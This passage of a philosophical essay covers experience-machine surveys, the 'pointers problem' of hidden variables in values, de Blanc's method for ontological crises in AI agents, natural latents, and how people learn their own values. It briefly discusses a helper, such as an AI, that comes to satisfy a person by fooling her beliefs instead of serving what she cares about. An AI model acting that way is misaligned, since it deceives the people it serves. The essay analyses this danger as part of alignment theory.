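| Leave for Monaco (D = −10) | Stays | Leaves | 50% |

A population with equal numbers of each would give answers much like the real ones. The prison result in particular shows only that people won't accept just anything for the sake of reality, since a person may care a good deal about something and still not go to prison for it.

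This doesn't show that half of people value reality. Some students may have left the machine out of curiosity, or because they hoped their real lives would be better. Others may have stayed out of loyalty to the family and friends they had known there, rather than out of bias. Each group also had only 24 students, so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student.

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, accepts that status quo bias distorts responses to Nozick's version, but finds that it and other irrelevant factors also affect responses to the proposed replacements. He ran several experiments to find a fairer version. In the version he settled on, a stranger has been moving between real life and the machine without knowing it, and must now choose one of them for good. Neither option is the status quo, and respondents are not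 choosing for themselves. Responses were much more evenly divided.

*Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018) describes how hedonists have used such results to argue that there is no widespread intuition against their view. Some philosophers reply that their own judgments should count for more because their training protects them from these biases. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports evidence that the training doesn't protect them. It also mentions that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently.

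That last finding is a problem for the view that contact with reality is part of everyone's welfare, but it is not evidence that people care only about their own beliefs. Those who advise the stranger to enter want him to have a pleasant life. They may be hedonists about his welfare, but they still care about something outside their own minds, since they will never experience that life themselves.

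De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, again attributes people's refusal to status quo bias and risk aversion. He also cites virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. The example shows that people can do without real buildings and landscapes, but the other users of Second Life are real people. If someone found out that the friend she had talked to there for years was a program with no feelings, she might well think she had lost something, although none of her past experiences would have changed.

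The experience machine also raises a problem for theories that identify welfare with getting what one wants. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions the usual view that the machine refutes hedonism and leaves those theories untouched. Desire theories imply that plugging in is bad for people who want real friends, but they don't seem to imply that it is bad for someone who wants only the experience of friendship. That won't satisfy those who think the machine would be bad for everyone. A theory of what people want, rather than of what is good for them, avoids this problem because it can allow that people differ.

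Nozick's machine is a poor test of whether someone cares about another person's condition, because it also changes the subject's own work, friends, character and surroundings. A better test would leave these alone. Suppose Ana's father is gravely ill, and she must choose between two outcomes. In the first, he recovers, but she will believe for the rest of her life that he died. In the second, he dies, but she will believe that he recovered and moved somewhere too remote to visit. Either way, she will forget having chosen. On the scale used so far, a daughter who wants him to be well gets 100 from the first outcome and 0 from the second, while one who wants only to believe he is well gets 0 and 100. Unlike Nozick's choice, this one involves no tank, and neither outcome is the status quo.

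Most people would probably say they would choose their father's recovery. Stich's hedonist would choose it too, if he can't help assuming he will suffer for any failure to help. And since the question is hypothetical, a person can answer as a loving daughter would without having to live with the grief.

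## What if the hidden variable does not exist as we imagine it?

A daughter who would choose her father's recovery over a comforting belief assumes that there is a fact about whether he recovers. The calculations about Ana all depended on the same assumption. But people have cared just as sincerely when that assumption was false. A woman who puts out food for her dead grandmother's ghost wants the ghost to be content, not merely to think that it is, even though the ghost probably doesn't exist.

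In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth uses ghosts to show a conflict between two ordinary convictions. One is that we care about the state of the world, not just our estimate of it. The other is that we care about it in terms of people, trees and happiness, not molecules, since people had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields. But people, trees and happiness are variables in our model of the world. We infer them from sights and sounds, and we may be wrong about which of them exist. Each variable seems to point to something real to the person who has the model, and the pointers problem is to say what, if anything, it points to.

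### Why "the true value" needs a rule

Ana wants her father to be well, and W stands for his wellbeing. Four steps lead from there to the problem.

1. Ana's utility depends on W, which is a variable in her model.
2. Her model gives her probabilities for W after each piece of evidence. It would do so even if nothing in the world corresponded to W. A believer in ghosts can treat creaking floorboards as evidence of her grandmother's mood and update on them impeccably.
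3. To call Ana's estimate right or wrong, we have to compare it with the true value of W. The world is in some complete state ω, which physicists might describe in terms of particles and fields, and nothing in that description carries the label "W".
4. So we need a rule r that assigns a value of W to each state of the world. The true value is r(ω), and the utility Ana actually gets from an action a is U(a, r(ω)).

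We can't get the rule from observation, because observation tests only what a model predicts about observations. Two models can make the same predictions about every phone call Ana will ever get and still have different hidden variables behind the calls. We can't get the rule from her choices either, because we could average W out of her utility function and still predict the same choices.

The lack of a rule is a problem for anyone who wants to help Ana and knows more than she does. Suppose a doctor or a computer program has a much better model of her father. If the helper plans with Ana's model, it will repeat her mistakes, but if it plans with the better model, it may find that Ana's utility is undefined, because that model may not contain W. Hibbard's agents, which compute utility from a learned model, have the same problem.

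The rule can be missing or doubtful because nothing corresponds to the variable, because several things do, or because a better model has replaced the one that included it.

### When nothing corresponds to it

If there are no ghosts, whether a believer has what she wants depends on what exactly she wants. A woman who wants every ghost to be content has what she wants, since there is no discontented ghost. If she wants her grandmother's ghost to be content, she doesn't have what she wants and can't get it. Nobody can do anything for the ghost in either case, but a helper can still make her believe that it is content. A helper who notices that her reports improve when she believes this may therefore end up treating her as if she cared about her estimate of the ghost's contentment, although she never did.

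Abram Demski, in a follow-up essay also titled *The Pointers Problem*, considers a harder case, in which a community bases its ideas of honesty, diligence and family loyalty on keeping the ghosts of its ancestors happy. When its members learn that there are no ghosts, they might keep these values and drop the explanation. They might instead drop everything the ghosts justified and be left with things like physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they might try to work out what they would have valued anyway.

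Asking "What's good about that?" would help decide between these reactions. A believer still has a reason to be honest only if she valued honesty for itself, and not just because it pleased the ghosts. Many believers couldn't say whether they did, because until now both motives had led them to act the same way.

### When several things correspond to it

Ana's word "well" might refer to her father's health, his mood or his satisfaction with his life. The three tend to rise and fall together, so she usually doesn't need to choose between them. But she does when something moves them in different directions, such as a new heart drug that would make him healthier but leave him listless.

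| | Health | Mood | Satisfaction with life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 50 | 80 | 60 |
| With the drug | 80 | 40 | 65 |

The drug makes Ana's father better off if "well" means healthy or satisfied, and worse off if it means cheerful. A doctor who is never wrong can't help her, because she already knows all six numbers and lacks only a rule for judging which outcome is better. If she wants her father to be well for his own sake, she could ask which outcome he would prefer and adopt his standard, though he may be no clearer about it than she is.

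Demski's example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes symptoms, but many psychologists believe it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. A model that links five symptoms directly can need ten links, one for each pair, while a model with a single hidden cause needs only five to account for all their correlations. The model with the hidden cause may therefore be simpler and quicker to use even if no such cause exists. This is a good reason to use the model for prediction, but not to care about the cause apart from the symptoms.

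*Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt's view, from 1984, that hidden variables contain nothing beyond the observed variables and what the model specifies. On this view, saying that verbal ability is what certain tests have in common is only shorthand for the correlations between the tests. This is plausible for a factor that a researcher has extracted from test scores and named, but much less plausible for pain, since a man who never groans or complains can still be in pain.

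### When a better model replaces the old one

Suppose a programmer tells an artificial agent to keep a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its goal no longer has an obvious meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists. The paper proposes a method for carrying the goal over to the new ontology.

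The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states, which change and give rise to observations as in Kaelbling et al.'s row of squares. A map φ translates each state j of the new model into probabilities φ(i, j) for the states i of the old one. If U₀ is the old utility function, the new one is

U₁(j) = Σᵢ φ(i, j) U₀(i).

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second map, ψ, from the old model to the new. He looks for the pair of maps that best allows each model to imitate the other. Say the agent wants to predict the effect of an action in the new model. It should be able to translate its present state into the old model, work out the effect there and translate the result back. If T₀ and T₁ are the tables of transition probabilities for that action, and A₀ and A₁ give the probabilities of each observation, the maps should make

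ψT₀φ close to T₁, and A₀φ close to A₁.

The same should hold with the two models exchanged. De Blanc measures the mismatches by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as one becomes a worse approximation to the other. A program then adjusts φ and ψ little by little to reduce the total divergence.

De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It wants to stand at the right end and believes the corridor has four squares, but then discovers there are five. The table gives the best translation from ten runs of the program and the resulting utilities for de Blanc's goal and for another goal the agent might have had.

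| Square in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was old square 4, the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's goal, the method gives the obvious result that the agent should stand at the new right end. The other goal is harder because the old third square was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, and no square in the new corridor is both. The method favours the square next to the right end. If the agent had wanted to be two steps from the left end, perhaps because there was a socket in the wall there, it would go to the wrong place, because the old utility function recorded which square it wanted but not why.

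De Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. This is a serious limitation when we care about something we can't get evidence about. For example, a model might have two possible states for someone who went missing ten years ago, one in which the person is living a happy life and one in which the life is unhappy. Neither state ever changes, and no news comes from either. A translation that swaps the two states fits exactly as well as one that matches them correctly, so the method could turn a wish for the person's happiness into a wish for their misery. A more detailed model would help if happy and unhappy lives developed differently in it, even if we couldn't observe the difference.

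De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes the paper as a preliminary attempt and says much work remains to understand when a model's variables can change without changing its answers.

An exact translation may not exist. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines one kind, a linear function that turns one model's features into another's. If what Ana means by wellbeing were always half health, three-tenths mood and two-tenths satisfaction, such a function could calculate it from a description of a life in those three terms. But if two lives with the same description could differ in what she cares about, no function of the description, linear or not, could recover the difference.

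A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* proposes building the translation in from the start. The agent begins with a deliberately vague model in which its utility is defined, and it considers only detailed hypotheses that come with a map back to that model. Every hypothesis it can consider then has a utility, so no discovery leaves it without a goal. But it can never consider a world that doesn't fit the vague model. For example, if the vague model required ghosts, the agent would have to count something in every world as a ghost.

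### Do other minds have the same variables?

Wentworth doesn't think most of what we care about is like ghosts. The word "tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree tells us something about the next. An alien with a very different model of the world could notice this too. Wentworth hopes many of our hidden variables correspond to real patterns like this one, so that other minds will have a use for them.

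Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one person's hidden variable can always be calculated from another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each has a hidden variable that fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. Once Alice knows the value of hers, learning X₁ would not improve her prediction of X₂, and the same is true for Bob with his. Alice's variable is a natural latent if she could also work out its value from either X₁ or X₂ alone. In that case, anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can calculate the value of Alice's, whichever such variable Bob uses.

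Alice can be sure of a translation if she can work out her hidden variable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Anything she can learn from each of them is information the two share, and Bob's variable has to account for all the information they share. The condition is also necessary, because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable.

An example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. A physicist can estimate it very precisely from a small region, and two regions that are not too close together have little else in common. The theorem also tolerates small errors. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two sets of 1,000. Both sets almost always have the same majority, and knowing the second set leaves, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

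Ana's father's illness isn't a natural latent for two phone calls, because one call doesn't settle whether he is ill. But if his condition lasts, his illness is nearly a natural latent for two sets of fifteen calls, because he would sound bad on about twelve calls in each set if he were ill and on one or two if he were well. Any doctor whose model explained the connection between the two sets would therefore need a variable that almost determines whether he is ill, even if the doctor never used the word "ill".

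But the theorem covers only what shows up in both sets. If Ana's father has learned to sound cheerful when he is miserable, his misery leaves no trace in the calls, and a model can explain them perfectly without it. Other observations, such as how he sleeps, might reveal it, but Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist. The guarantee is weakest for facts that leave little evidence, which is where it matters most whether someone cares about the state or only about her estimate of it.

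### Who decides what counts as the same thing?

Demski doubts that a helper should look for the most faithful translation. All the translations may be bad, and a helper who uses the best of them won't notice that it has failed. He starts from what the person being helped believes. Ana can believe that someone else's model of depression is better than her own. If she met a psychiatrist whose theory had led to better treatments, she might trust his judgment of how depressed her father is more than hers.

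On Demski's view, a helper should use models that the person believes will track what she cares about. According to her own model, the helper's estimate has to agree with the truth. If it only had to agree with her estimate, the helper could succeed by fooling her. The community that believed in ghosts could use the same approach. Its members may not trust their first reaction to the news and may want help thinking it through. What happens to their values should then be determined by the way of revising beliefs that they endorse.

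This is more convincing than a purely structural translation, because it can take into account why someone wanted a thing. But it gives the person a lot of freedom. Demski accepts that where a hidden variable may not objectively exist, we have to decide what would make one model of it more accurate than another. A daughter could then redefine "well" as "cheerful on the phone" and never again be wrong about whether her father is well. To rule this out, she has to judge the new definition by the standards she had before she was tempted to adopt it, just as Ana can see beforehand that a plan to receive only cheerful letters won't help her father.

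Some people think the worry is exaggerated, because real values persist when our model of the world changes. We didn't stop valuing one another when we learned that people are made of atoms. On this view, a believer who loses her faith keeps her values but finds that the world contains less of what she values than she thought, as someone does when a favourite restaurant closes.

The example of atoms is easy because the new model still contains things that talk, laugh and suffer as people did in the old one. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong contrasts easy cases, such as a car of a slightly different colour, which is obviously still a car, with extreme changes of model, where it is not clear what to do. The claim that real values always survive is also hard to test. If we say that a value lost along with the old model was never a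 real one, no example could refute the claim.

Ana's concern for her father has parts of both kinds. Any model likely to replace hers will still include a man who can be in pain, so her wish that he not suffer should survive. A better model is less certain to include a single quantity called his wellbeing. If it doesn't, she will have to decide how much his health, mood and satisfaction each matter.

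### When the hidden variable is one's own values

Ana may feel that she would be discovering what she values rather than deciding it. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, David Lorell and John Wentworth describe someone who thinks he values power even if getting it does some harm to others. When the time comes, he finds he is squeamish about stepping on people to get it, and realises he always would have been. He was wrong about his values, as one can be wrong about any hidden variable.

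He needs evidence to learn about his values, but no one seems able to infer how the world ought to be from facts about how it is. Lorell and Wentworth suggest that the brain uses its own reward signals, such as pleasure and disgust, as this evidence. They compare this to the agent designed by Everitt and Hutter, which treats reward as evidence about a true utility function.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 0.5 chance that she really values looking after her father and doesn't just feel obliged to. She would feel content after a day with him with probability 0.9 if she values it and 0.3 if she doesn't, so feeling content raises her probability to 0.75. But if she had drunk enough wine to feel content in either case, her probability should stay at 0.5. Lorell and Wentworth make the same point about the rush from a drug. People who know that drugs interfere with reward signals needn't conclude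 from the rush that their values have suddenly changed.

Lorell and Wentworth compare values to an unfamiliar object in a computer-generated video. No such object exists, but viewers can still recognise it from one moment to the next and discover a scratch on it. It is a thing to the extent that the simplest description of the images treats them as views of one object. Similarly, Lorell and Wentworth don't claim that values exist outside a person's reward signals. A person has values to the extent that the simplest description of those signals treats them as coming from one consistent valuation. They concede that this might be false of human beings.

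The same test distinguishes a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. If two valuations, one earlier and one later, describe a person's signals more simply than a single valuation does, her values have changed. Having a child or growing old may change a person's values in this way. In the discussion of the essay, a critic mentions rats that avoid salt until they are short of it and then seek it out. It may be simpler to describe the rats as always valuing a steady balance in their bodies than to say that the value they placed on salt changed.

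Critics answer that there may be no fact about what a person values. One points out that some people say they love a drug, while others say it has taken over their reward system. Both groups may feel the same rush, but whether they treat it as evidence of their values or as interference seems to depend on whether they already approve of taking the drug. If so, such feelings can't settle what they value. Another critic describes a child who learns to enjoy dutiful work because her friends admire it. With different parents, she might have learned to enjoy solving puzzles instead, so it seems wrong to say that she discovered a love of duty that was there all along.

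A reply from Lorell and Wentworth's side is that the facts often don't fully settle the value of a useful hidden variable. In a simple model of a gas, the temperature determines how widely the particles' velocities vary. Even someone who knew every velocity could only estimate the temperature, with a typical error of about 10 per cent from 200 velocities and 0.1 per cent from 2 million. The comparison works if a person's signals leave her values only slightly uncertain, but it doesn't help much with the drug, where the two descriptions differ on whether a large part of someone's life is good.

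A third objection is a thought experiment in which your brain loses all its reward signals and you get a controller that lets you program new ones. You would presumably use your values to choose the signals, so the signals could no longer be your evidence for the values. The reply is that this is like restoring a lost database from a temporary copy, which doesn't stop the database from being the authoritative record in normal use. But if the copy of your values was good enough to guide you when there were no signals, it is hard to see why it should always give way to the signals when the two conflict.

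The dispute affects what Ana gains by thinking about the heart drug. According to Lorell and Wentworth, a person who is unsure of her values should average over the possibilities, as she does with any other uncertainty. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that Ana values her father's health, 0.3 that she values his mood and 0.2 that she values his satisfaction, and that the scores in the earlier table are on a common scale. On average, the drug is worth 65 to her and going without it is worth 61. If reflection would reveal which of the three she has valued all along, she could choose the better option in each case and expect 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 65 = 77, so reflection is worth 77 − 65 = 12.

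Suppose there is nothing to discover. The three numbers are simply the weights Ana gives to health, mood and satisfaction, and reflection would make her settle on one of them with the same probabilities. She would then choose the drug with probability 0.7 and refuse it with probability 0.3. By her present weights, the expected value of reflecting is 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 61 = 63.8, which is 1.2 less than the value of choosing the drug now. Because the possible gain from reflection is ten times this loss, she should reflect if she thinks there is even a one-in-ten chance that there is something to discover.
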